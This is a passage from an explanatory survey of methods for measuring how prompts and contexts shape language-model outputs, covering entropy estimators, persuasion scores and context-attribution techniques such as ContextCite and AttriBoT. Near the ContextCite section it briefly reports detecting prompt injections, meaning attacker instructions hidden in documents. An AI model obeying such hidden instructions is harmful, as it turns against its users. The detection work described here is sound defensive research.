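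Zhang and colleagues also tested free-form responses, asking GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to encourage a patient to do physical therapy after surgery. They sampled 100 responses per prompt and turned each one into a point with an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. They then measured how widely the points spread.

The spread generally fell as they added details about the therapy and how to persuade the patient. It barely changed between some prompts, which they attributed to the new details being already implied. The spread rose when they inserted unrelated sentences, such as one about Immanuel Kant and one about sport in Melbourne. It also rose when they replaced some of the detail with extra tasks, such as planning the patient's day, while keeping the prompt the same length.

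These explanations are plausible, but Zhang and colleagues have no independent measure of how informative a prompt is. If an addition doesn't lower the spread, one can always call it redundant or irrelevant afterwards. A prompt with several tasks also isn't obviously less informative than a prompt with one, since it describes a wider job that more responses would suit.

The spread of embeddings depends on both how far apart the responses are and how many kinds there are, so it is not an entropy. There are three common ways to estimate entropy itself.

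#### Token-level averages

By the chain rule, the entropy of a whole response is the expected sum of the entropies of the next-token distributions along the way:

H(Y | x) = E[H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T]

Here H_t is the entropy at position t, T is the length of the response, and E is the average over responses sampled from the model. Dividing the sum by T, the usual correction for length, can hide uncertainty about the answer. Suppose a 100-token response is predictable apart from one word, which is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". The total entropy is 1 bit and the average is 0.01 bits per token. Adding the instruction "answer in one word" would raise the average to 1 bit per token, although the model is no more uncertain about the answer than before.

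The total has a different weakness. It includes the entropy from every choice between synonyms, so it can rise when part of the prompt settles the answer but invites a longer explanation.

#### Sampling whole responses

A researcher can instead sample N complete responses and average their surprisals:

H(Y | x) ≈ −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | x)

This estimates the entropy of the exact string, so it also counts differences in wording. It requires the probability of each response. Counting identical strings gives an estimate without those probabilities, but with N samples that estimate cannot exceed log₂ N bits, which is 6.6 bits for 100 samples. If two prompts each produce 100 different strings, the estimate is 6.6 bits for both, even if one prompt allows far more possible responses than the other.

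Zhang and colleagues print a formula for estimating entropy from 3,000 sampled responses that multiplies each log-probability by the response's probability. This counts probability twice, because likely responses already turn up more often in a sample. The estimate can therefore fall as uncertainty rises. For four equally likely responses, the printed formula gives 0.5 bits when the true entropy is 2, and for 1,000 it gives 0.01 bits when the true entropy is 10.

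#### Grouping samples by meaning

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, is the entropy over groups of responses that have the same meaning. To form the groups, a second model typically checks whether each of two responses implies the other. Suppose five samples are "Edinburgh", "It is Edinburgh", "Edinburgh, Scotland", "The capital is Edinburgh" and "Glasgow". The entropy is 2.32 bits if each string counts as a different answer, but grouping by meaning puts the first four together and reduces it to 0.72 bits.

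Entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning is usually closer to what a person wants to know, but it depends on the model that does the grouping. If that model separates two paraphrases, the entropy is too high, and if it merges two different answers, the entropy is too low. Small samples also make the estimate coarse. Five equally weighted samples can produce only seven different values. If all five are in one group, moving one to its own group raises the entropy from 0 to 0.72 bits. It would therefore be hard to detect a part of the prompt that has only a modest effect.

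Some versions, such as the one in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026), weight each group by the probabilities of its sampled responses. This can repeat the double counting. For example, two answers might have true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, each with a single wording, and a sample of five might split four to one. If repeated responses stay in the sum, the groups have weights of 3.2 and 0.2, and the entropy estimate is 0.32 bits instead of the true 0.72.

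None of these estimates can detect an error that the model repeats. When Taparia and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B for Walter Matthau's first film, it consistently answered "The Gangster", so the semantic entropy was zero. The dataset gives the answer as "The Kentuckian".

### The effect of chat formatting

Part of a prompt can also change entropy without adding any information about the task. Models trained as assistants take their input in a chat template, a set of markers that show which text belongs to the user and which to the assistant. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that this formatting strongly affects how certain a model is.

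The median per-token entropy of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was 0.02 nats on its own chat responses and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages without a template. This comparison changes the text as well as the format, so a second experiment used identical responses to 20 prompts in three formats: as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn and without a template. The entropy was lowest in the assistant's turn. Format had only a modest effect on entropy in the base model, which has had no assistant training.

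Each of five assistant models also had lower entropy when reading its own responses than when reading any other model's. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token for models with about 70 billion parameters and close to zero for models with 2 billion. G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to how surprising the tokens were. When they altered a model's internal activity to resemble its state after a surprising token, its output entropy rose.

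This complicates ablation. After removing part of the prompt, a researcher can either have the model write a new response or recompute the entropy along the old one. The model might no longer write the old response, so the entropy along it could rise because the text has become unfamiliar, even if the model is no less certain of the answer. Generating a new response avoids this, but the two entropies then come from different texts. In either case, the chat markers should stay in place, because removing them along with an instruction would mix the effects of the two changes.

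G. and Lindsey also compared vague prompts, such as "Think of a food", with specific ones, such as "Describe haggis", each followed by a request to explain why it is interesting. They began the response to both prompts with the opening words of the model's own response to the specific prompt ("Haggis is") and let the model continue. For all eight subjects, the assistant model had higher entropy after the vague prompt, which fits the idea that it had planned to write about something else. The base model instead had higher entropy after the specific prompt. Their explanation is tentative, and they used only ten continuations per condition, but the direction of the effect evidently depends on the model's training as well as on the prompt.

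### Prefixes that name the task

Many people begin a prompt with a line such as "You are a Math Expert", hoping for a more reliable answer. *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2026) tests such prefixes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The paper examines routing, in which a system sends each task to a suitable specialist, and the common belief that a clear routing signal makes a model's internal activity sparser and its output more certain.

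The researchers used about 600 tasks in mathematics, formatting and common sense. For each task, they compared no prefix, a correct tag such as "[RouteTag=math]", a wrong tag, a meaningless tag and a sentence naming an expert role. They sampled five responses each time and averaged the token entropies.

Contrary to the belief, the correct tags and expert sentences made the models' internal activity denser, while the meaningless tags had almost no effect. Density was only weakly linked to entropy. With the expert sentence, the correlation between the increase in density and the drop in entropy was 0.31 for Qwen3 8B, 0.19 for Mistral 7B and 0.14 for Llama 3.1 8B, so density explained only about 10%, 4% and 2% of the variation. With the correct tag, the correlations for Mistral and Llama were below 0.05.

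Zhang, Li and Li describe the correlations for Mistral and Llama as near zero, which is a better description of the results for the tags than for the expert sentences. Their tests may also overstate significance, because they may have treated five samples from the same task as independent. The p-values for a related set of correlations imply about 3,000 data points, which is five times the number of tasks.

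The study's tables do not include the average change in entropy for each prefix, so the study does not establish whether naming an expert makes a model more certain. It is still good evidence against using internal density as a stand-in for certainty.

### Entropy from connecting words

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, known as a chain of thought, much of the token entropy may come from words such as "wait" and "thus". Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate this from uncertainty about the substance. They divide the vocabulary into scaffold tokens, meaning connecting words and formatting, and content tokens, meaning everything else. If s is the total probability of the scaffold tokens, then

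H = H_b(s) + s·H_S + (1 − s)·H_C

H_b(s) is the entropy of the choice between scaffold and content, H_S is the entropy among scaffold tokens, and H_C is the entropy among content tokens.

Suppose that at one position the model is equally likely to write a connecting word or continue the calculation. Four connecting words are equally likely, while the next number is nearly certain, with H_C at 0.1 bits. The total entropy is 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 2.05 bits. At another position the model never writes a connecting word, and three numbers are equally likely, so the total entropy is 1.58 bits. The first position has more total entropy but far less uncertainty about the calculation, 0.1 bits compared with 1.58.

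Papamichalis and Ruane took the 20% of positions with the highest entropy and calculated what share ranked that high mainly because of the scaffold. The share was 26–41% in models trained on mathematics or on the output of a reasoning model, 19–24% in general, coding and instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5, and at most 3% in the older GPT-2 and Pythia. The calculation uses a fixed list of 71 connecting words plus formatting tokens, and other lists give different shares.

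A prompt part such as "check your work as you go" could therefore raise average entropy just by producing more places where a connecting word might appear. But a researcher can't safely ignore these words, because "wait" may lead the model to correct a mistake. In one reasoning model, Papamichalis and Ruane measured 0.81 nats of mutual information between the connecting word and the first content token after it, so the choice of connecting word affects what follows in that model.

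### Separating wording, knowledge and chance

A single entropy figure also doesn't explain why a model is uncertain, and the remedy depends on the reason. An unclear question needs rewriting, while a missing fact needs a source. Taparia and colleagues try to separate three causes by varying one thing at a time and computing semantic entropy over five responses:

- For input ambiguity, they have another model paraphrase the question five times and collect one answer to each version.
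- For knowledge gaps, they train five slightly different copies of the model and ask each the same question.
- For decoding randomness, they ask one model the same question five times with random sampling.

The three scores do not add up to a total because the causes interact. For example, an ambiguous question can also make repeated samples vary more.

Taparia and colleagues then tested whether each score predicts errors on factual questions (TriviaQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The figures below are the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

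| | Input ambiguity | Knowledge gaps | Decoding randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

On factual questions, the scores from varying the wording and from repeating the sampling both helped predict failures. The failure rate was 17% when both scores were low and 83% when both were high. The knowledge score predicted failures no better than chance, perhaps because the five copies came from the same original model and lacked the same facts.

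The label "input ambiguity" is also questionable, because a faithful paraphrase of an ambiguous question is just as ambiguous, and the model may answer every paraphrase according to the same reading. The score seems to measure sensitivity to wording. It is still useful for judging part of a prompt, since a sentence that lowers entropy under one phrasing of the question may not do so under another.

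Taparia and colleagues counted a response as correct if it shared enough of its wording with the reference answer. On the mathematics problems, Gemma's answers marked wrong tended to have lower uncertainty scores than those marked right. If the marks are accurate, a prompt part that lowered entropy could be making errors more consistent. The marks may be unreliable, though, because two solutions can share most of their words and end in different numbers.

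## How far a context moves a model from its prior answer

Entropy can stay nearly the same even when a sentence moves a model from one answer to another. This matters most when the model already favours an answer from its training. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) give the example of a statement that Harry hugged Voldemort, followed by a question about how friendly the two are. The statement may barely change the answer of a model that learned about their rivalry in training. If the same statement is about Susie and Alia, the model has little other information to use.

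Du and colleagues use "context" for the text before the question and "entity" for the person, place or thing in the question. One of their scores measures how much a context changes the answer distribution, and another measures how easily contexts in general can change the answer about an entity.

### Persuasion and susceptibility

The persuasion score of a context c for a question q is the KL divergence between the answer distributions with and without the context:

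ψ(c, q) = D(p(A | c, q) ‖ p(A | q))

Here A stands for the answer. Du and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their scores are in nats, but the examples here use bits.

The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over all contexts:

χ(q) = Σ p(c) ψ(c, q) = I(C; A | q)

If we write the divergence as a sum over answers, its average over contexts becomes the mutual information between the context and the answer, because p(c) times p(a | c, q) is their joint probability. Susceptibility therefore also equals H(A | q) − H(A | C, q). It is zero when no context changes the answer's probabilities and reaches its maximum, H(A | q), when the context determines the answer.

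Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and there are two equally common contexts, one supporting each answer.

| | Unfamiliar entity | Familiar entity |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A, context supports A | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Probability of A, context supports B | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Average probability of A | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| H(A \| q) | 1.00 bits | 0.47 bits |
| H(A \| C, q) | 0.29 bits | 0.41 bits |
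| Susceptibility | 0.71 bits | 0.06 bits |

In this example p(a | q) is the average over the two contexts, as Du and colleagues define it. As with PMI, a run with no context is a different baseline. If the model gives A a probability of 0.8 for the unfamiliar entity from the question alone, the two persuasion scores average 1.04 bits against this baseline. That is the mutual information of 0.71 bits plus the 0.32-bit divergence of the average distribution from the no-context one, with a small rounding difference. The divergence measures any shift that the contexts have in common.

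### Real and invented entities

Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as the capital of a place, from YAGO, a database of facts. For each relation, they sampled 50 real entities and had GPT-4 invent 50 more. They used templates to build 600 contexts per relation, split equally among plain statements, assertive statements with words such as "definitely", and negated statements. Each relation had two open questions and two closed (yes-or-no) questions. They ran six Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on public text.

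The type of context mattered in three ways:

- Relevant contexts, which mention the entity in the question, were significantly more persuasive than irrelevant ones for 95–100% of open questions and 83–100% of closed ones, depending on the model.
- Assertive contexts tended to be more persuasive than plain ones on closed questions, but not on open ones.
- In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, negated contexts differed significantly from plain ones for 88% of closed questions and 74% of open ones, but were more persuasive for some and less for others. Du and colleagues suspect that on closed questions the word "not" may simply make "No" more likely.

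The same model was significantly less susceptible on real entities than on invented ones for 73 of the 122 open questions and 61 of the closed ones. This difference generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest model, which is consistent with larger models having learned more about real entities. Susceptibility also fell as an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the correlation was only −0.23. Susceptibility ranged from low to high for rare pairs and was seldom high for very common ones.

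An entity's susceptibility score is an average over 600 contexts, only six of which mention that entity. If those six each scored 3 nats and the rest scored zero, the entity's susceptibility would be 0.03 nats. The reported scores may therefore depend mostly on how much sentences about other entities change the answer, in which case the name is slightly misleading.

Du and colleagues also checked whether persuasion scores matched the 6.9-billion-parameter model's answers. For 59% of open questions, scores were significantly higher for contexts whose answer the model repeated than for contexts where it kept its original answer. The same was true for only 34% of closed (yes/no) questions. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model accepted what the context stated, especially on closed questions.

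### Reversals and direction

In an appendix, Du and colleagues show why their score registers a reversal. It can be written as

ψ(c, q) = −Σ p(a | c, q) log p(a | q) − H(A | c, q)

The first term is the average surprisal of the new answers under the old distribution. An entropy change uses H(A | q) instead. After a reversal, the two entropies in that change cancel, but the first term is large because the new answer was improbable before.

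Pezeshkpour (2023) had already preferred KL divergence to entropy for a similar reason in *Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*. The study tests whether a model knows a fact by comparing its output before and after it receives the fact, on the assumption that a fact it already knows should change the output little. In one experiment, Pezeshkpour trained two older models, BERT and T5, on facts, some worded more completely than others, and checked how often each measure rated the more completely worded fact as better known. KL divergence did so only slightly more often than entropy, 74.5% against 72.2% for BERT and 67.8% against 66.4% for T5.

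The persuasion score still doesn't measure the direction of the change. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, imagine a question with four equally likely options and two contexts that both argue for option A. One context makes the model certain of A and the other makes it certain of B, but both have a persuasion score of 2 bits. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) uses instead, doesn't measure direction either.

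### The targeted persuasion score

Nguyen and colleagues ask the researcher to choose a target, and then measure how much closer the context brings the model to it. They use the Wasserstein distance, which treats each distribution as a set of piles of earth, one per answer. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other:

W(P, T) = min Σ γ(x, y) × cost(x, y)

Here γ(x, y) is the amount of probability moved from answer x to answer y, and the researcher sets the cost of each move. The minimum is over all ways of turning P into T. If Q is the answer distribution without the context, P the distribution with it and T the target, the targeted persuasion score (TPS) is

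TPS = W(Q, T) − W(P, T)

A positive score means that the context moved the model towards the target, and a negative score means that it moved the model away.

The formula becomes much simpler when the target is a single answer t. There is then only one possible plan, which moves all the probability to t. In the basic version, moving probability from any other answer to t costs 1, so W(P, T) is 1 − P(t) and

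BasicTPS = P(t) − Q(t)

This is the change in the target's probability. In the four-option example, with A as the target, the first context scores 0.75 and the second −0.25.

BasicTPS is the difference between the same two probabilities whose logarithms are compared in the likelihood gain. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 gives a BasicTPS of 0.009 and a likelihood gain of 3.3 bits, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.1 and 0.26 bits. BasicTPS thus gives more weight to changes that would often show up in the model's answers. It also can't be high when the target is already likely, since a context can add at most 0.05 to a probability of 0.95.

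Other costs can take account of how similar the answers are. For film ratings from 0 to 9, Nguyen and colleagues set the cost at the difference between two ratings divided by 9. If the target is 9, the score equals the rise in the average rating divided by 9. Suppose a model gives a film one of four ratings, and three reviews affect it as follows:

| | No review | Mild praise | Strong praise | Harsh review |
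|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Probability of 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of 7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Entropy change | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from no review | | 1.68 bits | 1.68 bits | 1.68 bits |
| BasicTPS towards 9 | | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Distance-based TPS towards 9 | | 0.27 | 0.40 | −0.13 |

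Entropy change does not detect the effect of any of the three reviews, and KL divergence does not distinguish between them. BasicTPS separates the strong praise from the other two reviews but does not distinguish the mild praise from the harsh review. Only the distance-based score ranks all three correctly.

For answers in words, the cost can be the distance between their embeddings. The score therefore depends on the researcher's choice of both cost and target. The method needs a finite list of answers, so it doesn't directly apply to free-form text.

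### Experiments with the targeted score

Nguyen and colleagues mostly compared their score with the model's most likely answer. In one experiment, they put a false statement about a place's official language before each of 500 questions to Qwen 2.5 7B. BasicTPS was generally higher when the model's most likely answer changed to the false one. Some contexts scored high without making the false answer the most likely one, because they still made it much more likely than before.

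In another experiment, Qwen models received nine positive reviews of a film and one negative review, which was placed in each of the ten positions in turn. The distance-based score was lower when the negative review came first or last than in the middle. The models' top ratings did not show this pattern. Llama 3B gave similar results, but the pattern was less clear in Gemma 7B.

In the most practical test, which concerned instructions, Nguyen and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 7B to place sentences from British party manifestos on a five-point left-to-right scale, with experts' ratings as the targets. Detailed definitions of the political terms had average scores of only 0.016 for economic sentences and 0.011 for social ones. Five rated examples averaged 0.062 for social sentences but −0.072 for economic ones, where on average they moved the model away from the experts' ratings.

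None of these experiments compares the targeted score with KL divergence on a real model. The argument for preferring the targeted score relies on definitions and worked examples. These show that it measures something KL divergence doesn't, but not how often the two would disagree in practice.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) provides evidence that BasicTPS and a distance-based score could disagree. Eight models rated 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then received an argument for a different rating. When that rating was four or more points from a model's own, the model lost confidence in its original rating but put almost no probability on the suggested one. The average rating still moved 7–24% of the way to the suggested one, compared with 30–50% when the suggestion was at most two points away. For the distant suggestions, BasicTPS would be close to zero and a distance-based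 score would be positive. The pattern did not hold for a small set of factual questions.

### Scoring whole answers

In their experiments, Du et al. and Nguyen et al. used next-token probabilities instead of whole-answer probabilities. If the old and new answers begin with the same token, the scores may not reflect the change.

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, tried to avoid this with a "coherent persuasion score". They sampled ten answers with the context and ten without, grouped each set by meaning, and averaged the token probabilities within each group. The score is the average KL divergence over every pairing of a group from one set with a group from the other. But the score can be nonzero even when the context has no effect. If the model gives the same two answers with and without the context, the average still includes the divergence between the group for one answer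 and the group for the other.

Their results also complicate the link between familiarity and susceptibility. In Llama 2 7B, uncertain or changeable answers were no easier to move than others. The score had a correlation of only 0.10 with the subject's popularity and almost none with the semantic entropy of the answer before the context. Its correlation with how often editors had changed the fact on Wikidata was stronger, at −0.27. Llama 2 switched to the context's answer in 78% of cases for facts that never change and 61% for facts that do.

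### Newer models and the wording of the task

Later experiments on newer models mostly record whether the answer changed. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) presented 18 open models with false claims phrased in 19 ways. They counted a model as persuaded only if it denied the true answer and affirmed the false one, so their measure also captures the direction of the change. Commands such as "Remember that…" and appeals to authority were among the more persuasive phrasings, while "might be" and claims attributed to someone's brother were among the less persuasive. Larger models tended to follow the context less than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models tended to follow it less than base models.

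Several commercial models nearly always change their answer to match a single sentence that contradicts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) placed a false statement before 450 factual questions and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In that condition, popular facts were harder to override in all five models tested. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, followed the false statement for 85% of the least popular facts and 54% of the most popular. Without the earlier answer in the conversation, popularity made little difference in four of the five models.

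The instruction had an even larger effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to rely only on the document, they followed the false statement almost every time, but when told to use their own knowledge, they followed it 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. A high persuasion score may therefore mean that the model treated the question as being about the supplied text, not that it had weak knowledge of the entity.

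## Tracing a response to the sentences of its context

The persuasion score treats a context as a single block, but a model's answer about a long article may depend on only two or three of its sentences. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines context attribution as finding the sentences that caused a response, which may differ from those that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and therefore gives a wrong answer, that sentence caused the answer but doesn't support it. A sentence can also support an answer the model already knew from training, in which case removing the sentence changes the response very little.

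### Fitting a linear model to random ablations

Leave-one-out scoring needs a separate run for every sentence. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, instead drops many sentences at once in random combinations and works out each one's contribution from the results:

1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Make n shortened contexts, dropping each source with probability ½.
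3. For each shortened context, compute the probability p of the original response. The response stays fixed, so the model doesn't generate anything new.
4. Convert each probability to its logit, log[p / (1 − p)].
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the sources present:

logit ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if it is absent. The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of source i.

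The logit is needed because a sum of weights can take any value, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one sentence raises the probability of a response from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second sentence has equal influence. Adding 0.4 twice would give an impossible probability of 1.3. On the logit scale, each sentence adds 2.2, and together they give a probability of 0.99. Using the logit instead of the log-probability matters mainly for short, likely responses. The probability p of a long response is usually so low that 1 − p is almost exactly 1, which makes its logit nearly equal to its log-probability.

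A linear model is easy to read, but it assumes that the effects of different sentences add together. This held approximately in one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, where Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica using a context of 98 sentences. Two of the sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the logits fell into four clusters depending on which of the two were present. The effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

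That example used only 32 ablations. Ordinary regression could not determine 98 weights and a constant from 32 results, because infinitely many combinations would fit them perfectly. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, which is regression with a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, which is reasonable if most sentences have no effect. To check this assumption, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of at least two. Few sentences met this threshold, even in long contexts.

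Dropping each sentence independently half the time also helps, because it keeps the presence of one sentence from predicting the presence of another. Under these conditions, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of sentences in the context and k is the number that matter. Doubling the context from 98 sentences to 196 would raise log d by only 15%, while leave-one-out scoring would need twice as many ablations.

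Users can also attribute a single statement within a response, and the same ablations can be reused for every statement. Because the method computes the statement's probability given the preceding part of the response, it can miss indirect effects of the context. For example, if a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the method may attribute the second sentence to nothing in the context, because the first sentence already gives the year of birth.

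### Testing whether the scores predict removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores in two ways. The top-k log-probability drop measures how much the response's log-probability falls when the k highest-scoring sentences are removed together, so a larger drop means that the method found more influential sentences. The linear datamodeling score tests the whole set of scores. To compute it, the researchers removed several random sets of sentences, added up the scores of the sentences that remained each time, and measured how well the ranking of these sums matched the ranking of the response's actual probabilities.

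They ran both tests with Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA has questions about Wikipedia articles, HotpotQA has questions whose answers combine facts from several documents, and CNN/DailyMail has news articles to summarise. With 32 ablations, ContextCite generally matched or beat leave-one-out scores, attention weights, gradients and similarity in meaning between the source and the response. No method can beat leave-one-out at finding the one sentence whose removal does the most damage, because leave-one-out measures that directly, but it can misjudge the effect of removing several sentences together. Attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama 3 but did poorly on Phi-3.

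In a further test on questions about short passages, the linear model predicted less well when the sources were single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on one another more than sentences do.

ContextCite was also good at finding prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. It ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time, though two of the test sets had only 20 and 22 examples. In one apparent miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, into which the researchers had inserted an adversarial string. ContextCite gave its top score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire rather than the string, but the model also refused when the string was absent.

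### Making leave-one-out scores cheaper

ContextCite's 32 runs per response are still too many for a service that answers millions of questions. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, return to leave-one-out scores and combine several ways of approximating them:

- Caching reuses earlier computation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the internal results for a token depend only on the tokens before it. After removing the 60th sentence of 100, the program can reuse its work on the first 59. This saves about half the computation in theory and gave a 1.6-fold speedup in practice, without changing the scores beyond rounding error.
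- Hierarchical scoring removes whole paragraphs first, and then scores single sentences only in the most influential paragraphs. On HotpotQA, the effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
- A smaller model from the same family can stand in for the large one. It scores the large model's response, so it never has to write that response itself. The scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion one, and even a 1-billion model reached 0.88.
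- The small model can also discard most sentences and leave the large one to score the rest. When the 8-billion model kept only ten sources, these included 85% of the ones with unusually high scores in the large model.

Combining these methods sped up attribution by more than 300 times, making it about 30 times faster than generating the response. Liu and colleagues report that AttriBoT is as accurate as ContextCite and needs far less computation. But they measure accuracy by agreement with the large model's leave-one-out scores, which ContextCite doesn't try to reproduce. The comparison shows that AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out well, but it doesn't establish that leave-one-out is the better measure. They also ran a more independent check, comparing the results with sentences that people had marked as important in HotpotQA. A 300-fold speedup reduced average precision, a measure of how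 highly the marked sentences ranked, by only 10%.

### Learning which attention heads to trust

Using attention weights adds almost no computation because the model calculates them anyway. A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which assigns weights to the earlier tokens when the model produces a new one. Averaging these weights over all the heads gives unreliable attributions, as the results on Phi-3 showed, perhaps because many heads have little to do with retrieving facts.

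Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore learn how much to rely on each head. In their method, AT2, the score of source i is

score(i) = Σ θ_h × A_h(i)

where A_h(i) is the attention that head h gives to source i while the model writes the response, and θ_h is a learned coefficient. They choose the coefficients that best predict the effects of random ablations on a set of training examples. These coefficients then apply to any new response from the same model.

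Training AT2 took 64,000 runs, with 32 ablations for each of 2,000 examples. ContextCite would use as many runs to attribute 2,000 responses. Once trained, AT2 attributes each new response in less than half the time of a single run. Its scores were about as good as those from fitting a separate linear model to many ablations for each response, even when average attention did badly. Training on a general dataset worked about as well as training on the task itself.

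AT2 also traced the answers of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model back to sentences in the reasoning it wrote before answering. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on a commercial model.

### A guarantee that does not depend on length

None of these shortcuts comes with a proof that the scores are accurate. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) give such a proof for leave-one-out scores in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, under an assumption they call stability.

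They attach a dial to each part of the prompt. At 0 the model reads the part normally, at 1 the attention heads ignore it completely, and in between they give it reduced weight. Let φ(w) be the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of the response, when the dials are set to w = (w₁, …, w_n). The leave-one-out score of part i is the change in φ when its dial goes from 0 to 1 and the others stay at 0. A Taylor expansion writes φ as a constant plus terms of first order, second order and so on in the dials. The measurement is stable if the coefficients shrink fast enough:

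‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

Here ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of the coefficients of order r. The bound must hold for every positive B, with an α(B) that doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. For B = 4, the limits on the first four orders are α(4) times 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256, so a few orders are enough for a good approximation. The assumption also limits the sum of the squared first-order effects, so only a few parts of the prompt can have large first-order effects, however long the prompt is.

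The algorithm gets the first-order effects of all the parts from one gradient calculation. It estimates the higher-order effects by repeating this calculation along random directions and averaging the results, and it computes the score exactly for the few parts with the largest expected errors. If φ is stable, every score is within an error proportional to ε with 99% probability, and the number of evaluations is proportional to √(log(1/ε)) / ε. Halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations, but a longer prompt doesn't increase it. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor. But each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run because it includes derivatives.

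Whether real language models are stable is mostly an open question. Liaw and colleagues tested one prompt on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, with 12 short passages and a question that only the seventh could answer. They scored that passage exactly and kept it in the prompt while estimating scores for the other 11. The coefficients shrank over the four orders they measured, but only for the function in which the most influential passage was fixed. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that with 12 passages, removing each one directly may be faster.

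### Attribution from text alone

All these methods need the probability of a fixed response, which many commercial interfaces do not provide. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by having the model write a new response to each shortened context and measuring how similar it is to the original response. The paper's method, MExGen, scores sentences first and then breaks only the most influential ones into phrases or words, which reduces the number of model runs needed for long documents.

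The scores depend heavily on the choice of similarity measure. In an example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a model reads a short biography of Beyoncé and answers that she was born and raised in Houston. Without the sentence about Houston, it replies that the answer isn't in the context, and the similarity to the original response is 0.01. Without the words "and raised", it replies that she was born in Houston, and the similarity is 0.4. The answer to the question is the same, but the score changes substantially because the wording is different.

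In one comparison on a small summarisation model, attribution scores from five similarity measures had a rank correlation of only 0.43 to 0.58 with scores from log-probability, although some of the similarity measures agreed closely with one another. The two measures closest to log-probability were BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts using a language model's representations of them, and a comparison of sentence embeddings. Comparing output text also misses small effects. For example, if removing a sentence lowers the probability of a one-word answer from 0.9 to 0.6, a model that always gives its most likely answer will respond exactly as before.

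Even so, text-only attribution did better than asking the model which parts it had used. Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how far the output moved from the original. A higher figure means that the ranking found more influential parts:

| Model and dataset | MExGen, linear model | MExGen, leave-one-out | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
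| DeepSeek-V3, XSUM | 12.7 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, CNN/DailyMail | 14.1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Granite 3.3 8B, XSUM | 15.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| Granite 3.3 8B, CNN/DailyMail | 11.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 |

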